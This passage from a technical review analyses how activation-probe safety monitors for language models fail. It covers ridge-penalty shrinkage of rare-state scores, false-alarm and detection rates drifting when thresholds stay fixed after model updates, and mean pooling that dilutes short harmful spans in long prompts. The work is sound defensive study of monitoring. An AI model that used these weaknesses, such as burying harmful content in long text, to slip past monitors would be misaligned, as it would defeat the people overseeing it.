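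A stronger penalty would reduce the overshoot but shrink predictions more on familiar text. It would make the probe's direction better at predicting proficiency in a new collection only if it also moved weight away from features specific to the old collections.

### Penalized logistic regression

In linear regression, unpenalized coefficients are correct on average under the standard assumptions, so any penalty makes them too small on average. In logistic regression with many inputs, however, unpenalized coefficients are systematically too large.

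In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) fit a model to 4,000 simulated examples with 800 independent inputs. The fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times too large, even though textbook rules of thumb treat five or ten examples per input as reasonably safe. Coefficients this large push predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1. A true score of 2, or a probability of 0.88, becomes a score of about 3, or a probability of 0.95. The coefficients were also noisier than classical theory predicts. In a related simulation, the coefficients for inputs with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula.

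Probes often have far fewer than five training examples per activation entry, which would mean about 18,000 to 26,000 labelled texts for activations with 3,584 to 5,120 entries. The training classes are therefore often perfectly separable, which lets unpenalized weights grow without limit. Gao and colleagues tested the training data of six datasets across 28 layers and found perfect separation in 152 of 168 cases. Some of their fits did not fully converge, so they treat the count as a diagnostic rather than an exact figure.

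Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, worked out what a ridge penalty does in this setting. For independent, normally distributed inputs, the fitted weights behave like

fitted weight = α · true weight + noise

Raising λ lowers both the multiplier α and the noise variance. Some intermediate λ gives the smallest mean squared error. A moderate penalty can correct inflated weights, but a stronger one makes them too small.

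Gao and colleagues adapt this theory to explain how λ affects their RAPTOR probes. They divide a probe's weights into a part that points in the true direction, with length α, and a perpendicular part that is noise, with length σ. For a given strength of the true signal, accuracy at a threshold of 0 depends only on the ratio α/σ. Multiplying every weight by the same factor changes the probabilities, but the same cases stay on each side of the threshold. The ratio also determines how much the probe's direction changes from one training sample to another. The cosine of the angle between two probes trained on separate samples is approximately

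α² / (α² + σ²)

If α is twice σ, the cosine is 0.8. In theory, accuracy need not rise or fall steadily as λ increases, which is a reason to try many values of λ.

RAPTOR tries 100 penalty strengths and picks the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Gao and colleagues compared it with a probe that used one preset strength, on six language models and six datasets. At the layer that did best in validation, tuning the penalty raised average test accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, to 86.6%. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training data, the median cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. Tuning improved stability in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

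Real activations are neither independent nor normally distributed, so Gao and colleagues also checked the theory on two language models. They varied the number of training examples and compared the probes' accuracy with predictions based on the theory. The median correlation was 0.90. That probably overstates the agreement, because for each combination of model, dataset and layer they reported the result for the penalty strength whose predictions best matched the ranking of the accuracies.

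A ridge penalty can still remove most of the weight that a logistic probe gives to rare states. Suppose three harmful examples in a balanced training set of 3,000 share a feature of size 5, and nothing else distinguishes them from harmless ones. RAPTOR minimizes the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, so its penalty strength relative to the summed loss is nλ, where n is the number of training examples. At a strength of 1,000, the feature raises the score by only 0.04, and an otherwise neutral case with the feature gets a probability of 0.51. At a strength of 1, the score rises by about 3.1 and the probability is 0.96. Both strengths are within the range that RAPTOR searches, from 0.01 to 10,000.

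Validation accuracy is little help in choosing between a stronger and a weaker penalty. RAPTOR sets aside about 16% of the examples for validation, so there is a roughly 60% chance that the validation set contains none of the three rare cases. Its search starts with the strongest penalty and moves to a weaker one only if that improves accuracy, so it keeps the stronger penalty when the two tie.

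## When shrinkage changes an alarm and when it does not

The worry about penalized probes rests on a short argument:

1. A ridge penalty pulls a probe's scores toward the average.
2. Extreme cases therefore get scores that understate them.
3. Alarms sound only for extreme scores.
4. A penalized probe therefore misses extreme cases that an unpenalized probe would catch.

Steps 1 and 2 are generally sound for graded probes on familiar text, but the conclusion needs a further premise, that either the threshold stays fixed or the shrinkage changes the order of the cases. An alarm sounds when a score reaches the threshold, which the operator sets. If all scores shrink in proportion and the operator adjusts the threshold to match, the same cases raise an alarm as before.

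### Why rescaling alone changes nothing

Let h be a strictly increasing function. A score s is at or above a threshold t exactly when h(s) is at or above h(t), so applying h to both the scores and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) uses this equivalence to prove that the detection rate and the false-positive rate are the same at matching thresholds. The share of alarms that are correct doesn't change either.

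AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so rescaling them leaves it unchanged. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) therefore describes AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability. Whether a monitor achieves that potential depends on its threshold.

In the running example, conversations with a true risk of 80 have an average prediction of 50, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so a threshold of 50 catches half of them. Suppose a penalty multiplies every prediction's distance from the mean of 20 by 0.7. The average prediction for these conversations falls to 41 and the standard deviation to 5.25. The same threshold is now 1.7 standard deviations above their average and catches about 4% of them. Moving the threshold to 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 41 restores the original decision for every conversation.

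| Predictions | Threshold | Share caught at a true risk of 80 | Alarms per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50% | 234 |
| Shrunk by a factor of 0.7 | 50 | 4% | 3 |
| Shrunk by a factor of 0.7 | 41 | 50% | 234 |

Leaving the threshold at 50 reduces both detections and false alarms. It has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original predictions to about 63. In all three rows, the AUROC for separating conversations with a true risk of at least 80 from the rest is about 0.99, so a team that tracked only AUROC would not notice the difference.

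Many operators adjust for shrinkage without thinking about it, because they calculate the threshold from the shrunken scores. If they set it at the score that 1% of harmless conversations reach, it shrinks along with the scores. So does a threshold that minimizes a weighted count of missed attacks and false alarms, like the one for the Gemini probes.

*proxymate* (2026) notes an exception for functions that turn different scores into ties, such as some rounding. If a system stores probabilities to two decimal places, logistic scores of 6 and 8 both become 1.00, and no later threshold can separate them. When a score ranks cases badly, *proxymate* recommends new inputs or a different model, because no strictly increasing adjustment can improve the ranking.

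### Four ways to lose alarms

An operator may set the threshold in the target's own units. In the running example, an alarm set at a prediction of 80 misses nearly all conversations with a true risk of 80, even without a penalty. Shrinking the predictions by 0.7 puts this threshold more than seven standard deviations above their average, so the alarm catches practically none of these conversations. Most of the misses are due to missing information, so removing the penalty would barely help. Lowering the threshold compensates for both causes but produces more false alarms.

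A yes/no probe usually has a fixed threshold at a probability of 0.5, and the effect of shrinkage on its alarms depends on the share of harmful examples in the training set. As the penalty grows, every probability moves toward that share, just as graded predictions move toward the average label. If the training set is balanced, the probabilities approach 0.5, so uniform shrinkage around that point moves no case across the threshold. It can still stop alarms at a threshold of 0.9. For example, multiplying a score of 3 by 0.7 gives 2.1, which lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.89. If only 1% of the training examples are harmful, the probabilities approach 0.01, and a strong enough penalty stops all alarms at a threshold of 0.5.

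Even without strong shrinkage, a threshold of 0.5 may be a poor choice. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) tested a logistic regression on card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. A threshold of 0.02 gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% and caught 83% of the fraud. Reaching a false-positive rate of 0.01% required a threshold of 0.9993. The default of 0.5 lies between these thresholds and is not tied to either false-positive rate.

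Operators may also keep an old threshold after the probe has been refitted. Developers refit probes when new attacks appear, and the new fit may use a different penalty. If the new predictions have 0.7 times the old spread, keeping the threshold at 50 produces the 4% in the table. A weaker penalty has the opposite effect and can give reviewers too many false alarms.

Berlin, who works on security detectors at Cisco, avoids this by converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale. A converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to a rate of 0.01%, so thresholds can stay the same from one release to the next. The conversion uses only harmless traffic. On payments that Berlin had not used to fit the conversion, the actual rates were within 2.3% of the intended ones for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. At 0.01% the error was 7.2%, but only 13 harmless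 payments reached that threshold, so the estimate is rough.

When a monitor adds scores from several probes, shrinkage in one probe can change how conversations rank, and a new threshold cannot fix that. Suppose one conversation scores 8 on probe A and 1 on probe B, while another scores 3 and 5. The totals are 9 and 8, so the first conversation ranks higher. If a refit halves probe A's scores, the totals become 5 and 6.5, and the second ranks higher. No threshold on the new total can flag the first conversation without also flagging the second. The developer has to put probe A back on its old scale or refit the weights of the sum. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used a weighted sum of two scores in a monitor.

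A ridge penalty can change the ranking of cases because it shrinks the probe's weights more along low-variance directions than along others. This often improves the ranking on familiar traffic, but it can make the ranking much worse for a rare dangerous state.

With a λ of 1,000, the predicted risk for the state with three training examples fell from 80 to 24. An ordinary conversation with a true risk of 50, carried entirely by a direction that keeps 95% of its coefficient, still gets a prediction of 48.5, so the penalty puts the milder case far above the dangerous one. The operator would have to lower the threshold to 24 to catch the rare state. If predictions for other conversations have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.6, about 35% of them would then raise an alarm.

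This kind of damage barely changes AUROC. If the rare state accounts for 1% of target cases, and the scores of those cases drop from above nearly all harmless conversations to above only 65% of them, AUROC falls by about 0.0035. The developer would have to measure detection separately for the rare state to see the loss.

### Telling a shift from a loss of ranking

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to simulate two kinds of failure under quantization, which stores a language model's weights at lower precision so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Adding a constant to every score left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed AUROC by up to 0.13.

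Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. Uniform shrinkage is like the shift because it scales signal and noise together. A penalty that removes a rare state's contribution weakens the signal for that state.

Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts each text's new score from its old one. If the points lie close to a rising line, the scores have mostly shifted or changed scale, and a new threshold will help. If they scatter widely, the ranking of the texts has changed. Varshney built these failures into the simulation, so it does not show how often each occurs in real monitors.

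### A frozen threshold after a model update

The closest experiment to keeping an old threshold for a refitted probe changes the language model instead of the probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced the model with a newer version while keeping the probes' weights, offset and threshold the same.

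The probes were logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, each fitted to 3,200 prompts, about half of them harmful. Their inputs were activations averaged over tokens, with each entry rescaled to a standard deviation of one. Shire and Kim tried eight penalty strengths at every second layer and chose the combination with the highest AUROC on held-out prompts. The chosen penalties were 333 to 1,000 times as strong as the software's default. The scale of the scores did not affect the choice, because AUROC depends only on their order.

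The study covers 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates are tested on two datasets each, which gives 18 comparisons. Nine comparisons start from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and use plain-text prompts. The other nine mostly start from models that already follow instructions, and use their chat formats. To reduce the influence of any one split, Shire and Kim randomly divided the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

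In the base-model group, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the other group, it at least doubled in two, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six. The table shows six of the 18 comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
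| Gemma-2-9B to its instruction-tuned version | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of instruction training | 1.1 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The largest rise took the average false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.) Detection also doubled, but only because the old threshold was now much less strict. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 matters most for missed danger, because the threshold became far too strict and detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in the first comparison and by 0.0043 in the second, and it changed by no more than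 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so nobody could tell from AUROC that one monitor had become too sensitive and the other too lax.

Some of the smaller changes are hard to separate from uncertainty in a threshold set by about ten harmless prompts. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more than it already did on the old model. For a 1% target, this stricter test confirmed damage in only two of the seven base-model updates on the first dataset (Mistral and Gemma). For a 5% target, where more prompts determine the threshold, it confirmed damage in six. The two groups of comparisons also differ in input format, so the lower count in the second group does not show that updating an instruction-tuned model is safer.

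False alarms can increase especially sharply on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the safe half of XSTest, a probe on a middle layer of Mistral-7B v0.1 flagged 5.3% of prompts before instruction tuning and 48.0% after it. The overall similarity of a model's activations before and after an update was of little help in predicting such increases. On a standard similarity measure where 1 is the maximum, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

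The penalty did not cause these shifts. The same weights produced the scores before and after each update, so any shrinkage was present both times. False-positive rates also missed their target when Shire and Kim used the much weaker default penalty. They had predicted that the scores of more strongly penalized probes would shift more relative to their spread, but the prediction failed.

Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments point to the content of the training instead. They trained Mistral-7B v0.1 for the same number of steps on either general instructions or a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged across layers, was about 5.5 to 5.8 times as large after safety training as after general instruction training. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that safety training may move harmless prompts toward the side of the probe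 that indicates harm. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Mean and spread

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes with two properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Their model converts each old score as follows:

modelled new score = new mean + (old score − old mean) · (new SD / old SD)

The ratio of standard deviations plays the same role as the factor of 0.7 in the running example, and the change in the mean adds a shift. The conversion can move many cases across a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change their order because it is strictly increasing.

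Small changes in the distribution of harmless scores can cause large errors in the expected false-positive rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the rate to about 15%. If the mean stays the same and the spread shrinks to 0.7 times its original value, the rate falls to about 0.04%.

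Before evaluating the second group of updates, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would reproduce the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of update-layer combinations. It did so in 57 of 63 (90%), while a version that allowed a shift but no change in spread did so in 46. Many of these rates had barely changed, so they were easy to reproduce. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 17 and the shift-only version in 9, so the change in spread does matter.

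The model uses a new mean and standard deviation calculated from the same updated scores whose false-positive rate it explains, so it is not a forecast. For practical use, Shire and Kim estimate the mean and standard deviation on a separate set of stored harmless prompts, then calculate how much of a bell curve with those values would exceed the threshold. This check needs no new labels. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the base-model group, it flagged 92% of those where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after the update worked about as well, flagging 94% and clearing 89%.

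### Re-setting the threshold

The operator can restore the false-positive rate by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from their scores. With 1,000 prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine base-model comparisons. The operator must keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold. The prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic for which the operator wants to control the rate.

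Choosing a threshold from scores on harmless inputs should restore the false-positive rate almost by construction, so the detection rate is more informative. In most of the nine comparisons, the detection rate at the new threshold was close to or above its level before the update. The exception was Mistral-7B v0.1, where it fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other. This remaining loss came from worse ranking near the threshold, which a new threshold cannot repair.

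### Checks based on AUROC

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, approached the same problem through ranking. Duan trained logistic probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts likely to lead to a refusal. Duan then applied 12 kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. Testing six layers and five training samples per probe gave 2,520 usable combinations.

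Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. Quantization caused big drops in 1.9% of combinations and no operational failures. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small weight matrices to the model, caused big drops in 43% of combinations, or 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantized. About 14% of the fine-tuned combinations, quantized or not, were operational failures. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. A ridge penalty also shrinks those directions most.

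None of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons would count as stale by Duan's criteria, not even the one in which detection halved. Among their 156 combinations of update and layer, a rule based on the same AUROC limits flagged only 2% of those where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Duan does not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so the two studies measure different failures.

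A similar gap appears in Tsatsos's work on distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the old probes rose or fell by only about 0.01. Shire and Kim point out that those probes still flagged more harmless prompts that sound alarming at their default threshold.

Duan's results also include losses that a new threshold would not repair. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was only 0.014, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was about 12 percentage points. For the harmfulness probes, the falls were 0.024 and 10 points. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate reflects changes in ranking at the top of the scale. It is imprecise here because each test set held at most about 150 harmless examples, so the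 one or two highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a 1% rate.

Most of the information the probes used was still in the updated activations. In 42 combinations that Duan examined, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A less demanding repair needs only unlabelled prompts. It fits a map from the updated model's activations back to the old model's, then applies the old probe. By Duan's AUROC criteria, this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it.

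Repairing the ranking does not guarantee a correct alarm rate. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold and tried two such maps, a ridge regression and a Procrustes map, which can rotate or reflect activations but not stretch them. The false-positive rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine base-model comparisons with the ridge map and in six with the Procrustes map.

A ridge map pulls the activations it reconstructs toward their average, which could narrow the spread of scores while the threshold stays fixed. This shrinkage could explain why the false-positive rate misses its target after an update, but Shire and Kim's evidence is mixed. In a separate test with weakly penalized probes, the Procrustes map brought the rate closer to its target than the ridge map did in six of seven updates, as expected if shrinkage were the cause. With the strongly penalized probes selected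 for the main study, it did so in only two of seven.

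## Averaging over tokens and the loss of short spikes

Many probes score every token of a text, and the monitor then combines these scores into one number to compare with its threshold. This step, called pooling, can weaken a brief sign of danger far more than a ridge penalty does. Averaging is a common pooling method, and it weakens a brief sign more as the text gets longer.

### How averaging dilutes a spike

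Let sₜ be the score of token t in a text of T tokens. With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average:

mean of (w·hₜ + b) = w·(mean of hₜ) + b

Suppose a dangerous passage raises the score by a on k of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The sum of the scores rises by a·k, so the mean rises by

a·k/T

A spike of 10 points that lasts 20 tokens adds 1 point (10% of the spike's height) to the mean of a 200-token text, but only 0.01 points (0.1%) to the mean of a 20,000-token text. By comparison, a state with only three training examples kept 7% of its coefficient in the earlier ridge example.

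*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this dilution for a difference that lasts a single token by comparing activations for paired versions of 5,030 true or false statements. The difference between the averaged activations pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the difference at the last token but was smaller by a factor equal to the number of tokens.

If every text had the same length, dividing by the number of tokens would only rescale the scores, and a lower threshold would compensate. Real texts vary in length, so averaging shrinks the same spike more in longer texts and changes how texts rank. In the same study, switching from averaging to the last token raised AUROC by 0.022 for probes built from the difference between class means, but did not improve logistic probes. The gain was largest on a dataset with long statements.

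Noise causes a further loss, even among texts of equal length. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean of T such scores has a standard deviation of 2/√T, which is 0.14 for 200 tokens and 0.014 for 20,000. The spike therefore lifts the mean by 7 standard deviations in the short text but only 0.7 in the long one. If each length has its own threshold, set for a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor catches almost every spike in short texts but only about 5% in long ones.

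Detection is harder in real traffic, because topic and style shift a text's average score by amounts that do not shrink with length. If those shifts had a standard deviation of 0.5, detection would fall to 34% in short texts and would be 1.1% in long texts, barely above the false-positive rate.

Averaging the training activations also makes a ridge penalty more damaging. In the earlier example, a state shifted the activation by 5 units in 30 of 3,000 training examples. The probe kept 43% of the state's coefficient and predicted a risk of 46 instead of 80. If the state occupies only a tenth of each text's tokens, the averaged shift is 0.5 units and its variance is 100 times smaller. The probe then keeps only 0.7% of the coefficient and predicts a risk of 21. An unpenalized probe would still predict 80, because its weight would be ten times as large.

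### Six pooling rules

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens. The table applies each to the 10-point spike, with every other token scoring 0. It uses their softmax temperature (φ = 5) and window width (w = 40 tokens).

| Rule | Pooled score | Spike in 200 tokens | Spike in 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σsₜ / T | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 10 | 10 |
| Last token | s at position T | 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 |
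| Softmax-weighted | Σ exp(sₜ/φ)·sₜ / Σ exp(sₜ/φ) | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Attention | Σ exp(qₜ)·vₜ / Σ exp(qₜ) | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest mean of w neighboring scores | 5 | 5 |

The last-token score is 10 if the spike reaches the end of the text and 0 otherwise. This is a simplification, because a language model computes its last activation from the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes this activation as containing a summary of the text, but a summary may well omit a detail from thousands of tokens earlier.

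Softmax weighting lies between the mean and the maximum. Lowering the temperature shifts the weighting from nearly equal across all tokens to concentrated on the highest scores. At a temperature of 1, the spike in the long text would score 9.6 instead of 0.07.

An attention probe learns two lists of weights. One produces qₜ, which determines how much a token counts, and the other produces vₜ, the score that goes into the weighted average. The table assumes that vₜ is 10 on the spike and 0 elsewhere, and that qₜ is 5 points higher on the spike. If this lead is g, the spike's share of the total weight is

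k·exp(g) / (k·exp(g) + T − k)

With a lead of 5, the spike gets 94% of the weight in the short text but only 13% in the long one. To get half the weight in the long text, it would need a lead of 6.9. Attention can therefore limit dilution, but a lead that is large enough in short training texts may be too small in long ones.

*LongGuard* (2026) found a similar decline inside six guardrail models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As the harmless text around a short unsafe passage grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention on that passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Weighting all tokens equally would have reduced it by a factor of about 128. When the added text consisted of copies of the unsafe passage instead, attention to unsafe text did not fall, so length alone did not cause the decline.

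If each token in a 20-token spike scores 10 and ordinary tokens score 0, the highest 40-token rolling mean is 5 however long the text is, because the best window contains the 20 spike tokens and 20 ordinary ones. A window of 20 tokens or fewer would fit inside the spike and give 10. Anthropic has used a related rule that takes the maximum of a moving average.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens before applying the probe, as in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. The resulting vector can combine values from many tokens, so it may not resemble the activation of any one of them.

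### The price of taking the maximum

Taking the maximum over tokens preserves the full height of a spike, but it also picks out the largest noise value. With the same noise as before, the highest-scoring token in a harmless text has a median score of 5.4 in 200 tokens and 8.0 in 20,000. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, gives the general rule that the largest of n independent, normally distributed noise values is close to √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This growth is slow, but at a fixed threshold of 7.8 it raises the false alarm rate from 1% of harmless 200-token texts to 63% of harmless 20,000-token texts, because the longer text has 100 times as many tokens that could cross the threshold by chance.

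Raising the threshold to 9.8 brings the rate for long texts back to 1%, and a 10-point spike still crosses the threshold almost every time. The maximum tends to miss a mild rise that lasts. The next table compares the two rules on a short spike and on a 1-point rise across the whole text, with the threshold set separately for each rule and length.

| Signal | Detected by the mean at 1% false positives | Detected by the maximum at 1% false positives |
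|---|---|---|
| 10 points on 20 of 200 tokens | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10 points on 20 of 20,000 tokens | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 point on all 200 tokens | nearly 100% | 7% |
| 1 point on all 20,000 tokens | nearly 100% | 11% |

Rolling means reduce the noise without averaging over the whole text. A window of w tokens divides the noise by √w, and a spike stands out most clearly when the window is as long as the spike. By Walther's formula, the smallest spike that a matched window can reliably detect in a long text is about

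√(2 ln(T/w) / w)

noise standard deviations high. For a 20-token spike in 20,000 tokens that is 0.83, or 1.7 points in this example. A single-token spike would have to reach about 8.9 points. Real windows gain less than this, because neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores and their noise does not cancel as well.

### Which rule worked for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes did well with the mean over tokens and badly with the maximum. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, using GPT-4o to generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then to write messages that people in those situations might send. The messages varied in tone and style, came in four languages, and ranged from about 20 to 200 words. To keep the probes from relying on words such as "emergency" or "trivial", the team trained a simple word-count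 classifier and removed the examples it classified most confidently.

The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The team tested them on six other datasets, including chat logs, tool-use tasks, medical records and mental health posts. The texts were up to 4,000 tokens long. GPT-4o labeled these datasets too. Human annotators agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time.

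Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means were also weaker overall, but nearly matched the best methods on a set of doctor–patient dialogues.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected about 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with about 55% for Llama-3.3-70B itself when prompted to classify the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users. They see the probe as a first filter, where many more false alarms are acceptable because a more compute-intensive monitor checks the flagged cases.

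In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. They add that the probe then outperformed every other monitor they tested, including the prompted 70B model. The margin over the 70B model is uncertain because the paper gives that model's mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Still, the gains suggest that much of the original shortfall came from the difference between synthetic and real text and had little to do with pooling.

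McKenzie and colleagues argue that taking the maximum gave weak results because stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while the maximum bases the score on the single most alarming token, whatever surrounds it. In their tests, one word could mislead even a probe with attention pooling. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they deleted "emergency".

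The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had other features that favored averaging. The texts were short, so averaging caused little dilution. About 2,900 of the training texts had only around 20 words, so a 40-token window often covered the entire text and the rolling-mean probe had little chance to learn from brief signals.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of detecting sounds in recordings, points out that when a model is trained with the maximum, only the highest-scoring moment in each recording contributes to learning. A probe trained this way likewise learns from one token per text, while a mean-pooled probe learns from all of them. The maximum may therefore have done badly partly because it produced worse weights.

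Even these short texts showed signs of dilution. A request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people in the street got a lower score than a harmful request would on its own. In another example, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. Learned weights can thus hide a spike in a text of any length.

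### Brief states and sustained ones

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that the better type of probe for Llama-3.1-8B depended on the behaviour being detected. For high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on unfamiliar data, while last-token probes had 0.69. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions, and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

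The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging mixed one informative token with many that were the same in both. The attention probe stayed competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer word. Bajwa and Poesio did not test taking the maximum over tokens. They caution that their probes may partly detect whether a reply repeats the user's words, though that signal would appear at the same token.

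In their high-stakes training texts, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that were the same in both classes. Leaving these out before averaging is a simple way to reduce dilution, because it roughly doubles k/T and therefore what a brief spike adds to the mean.

No method is consistently best on other datasets either. The research group EleutherAI found that mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection of classification tasks and lost to them on another. Attention probes with eight sets of learned weights mostly beat mean-pooled probes, but those with one set gave mixed results.

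*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models. The best rule had a mean AUROC of 0.780, only 0.016 above using the last token alone, but the gap widened to between 0.04 and 0.11 on six concepts of medium difficulty. Nearly all passages had 300 to 500 tokens, and several concepts, such as academic tone, are present throughout a passage, so the benchmark provides little evidence about brief signals in long texts.

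How a probe combines its token scores matters far more when prompts are long. Kramár and colleagues report that a mean-pooled Gemini probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while an attention probe with rolling means missed 3%.

The maximum of rolling means is the best default for a state that lasts a few dozen tokens, such as one harmful request in a long document, with a window about as long as the state. The plain maximum suits states so brief that even a short window would dilute them, if harmless tokens rarely score high. The mean suits a property of the whole conversation, such as its stakes, and the last token suits a signal that reliably appears at the end. Attention is a reasonable compromise when training and real texts have similar lengths.

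Audio research supports the same division, though more weakly than the arithmetic suggests. In *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data*, Tsubaki, Imoto and Ono (2022) scored sound detectors by a measure that combines missed events and false alarms. For keyboard typing, detectors using the maximum scored 12.1% and those using the average scored 10.7%. The average was only slightly ahead for the long rumble of large vehicles, with 14.8% against 14.6%.

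A probe's weights should suit the rule the developer chooses for scoring a text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes at the last token and then scored texts by the maximum over all tokens. AUROC was lower than with the last token alone in every case. The study did not fit any probe on all token positions, so the drop may come from the mismatch between fitting and scoring rather than from the maximum itself.

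When the length of a dangerous state is unknown, a monitor can run several window lengths at once, but they should not share one threshold. The noisiest short windows would determine that threshold, even though averages over long windows vary much less. Chan and Walther (2011) prove in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* that a shared threshold is optimal only for the shortest signals, even when each window's sum is divided by √w to put the noise on a common scale. Walther's remedy is to give each window length its own threshold, lower for longer windows. In theory, this detects signals of any length almost as well as if the operator had known the length in advance. The operator has to set the thresholds together to keep the combined false-positive rate within its limit.

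## Calibration of probe scores for rare events

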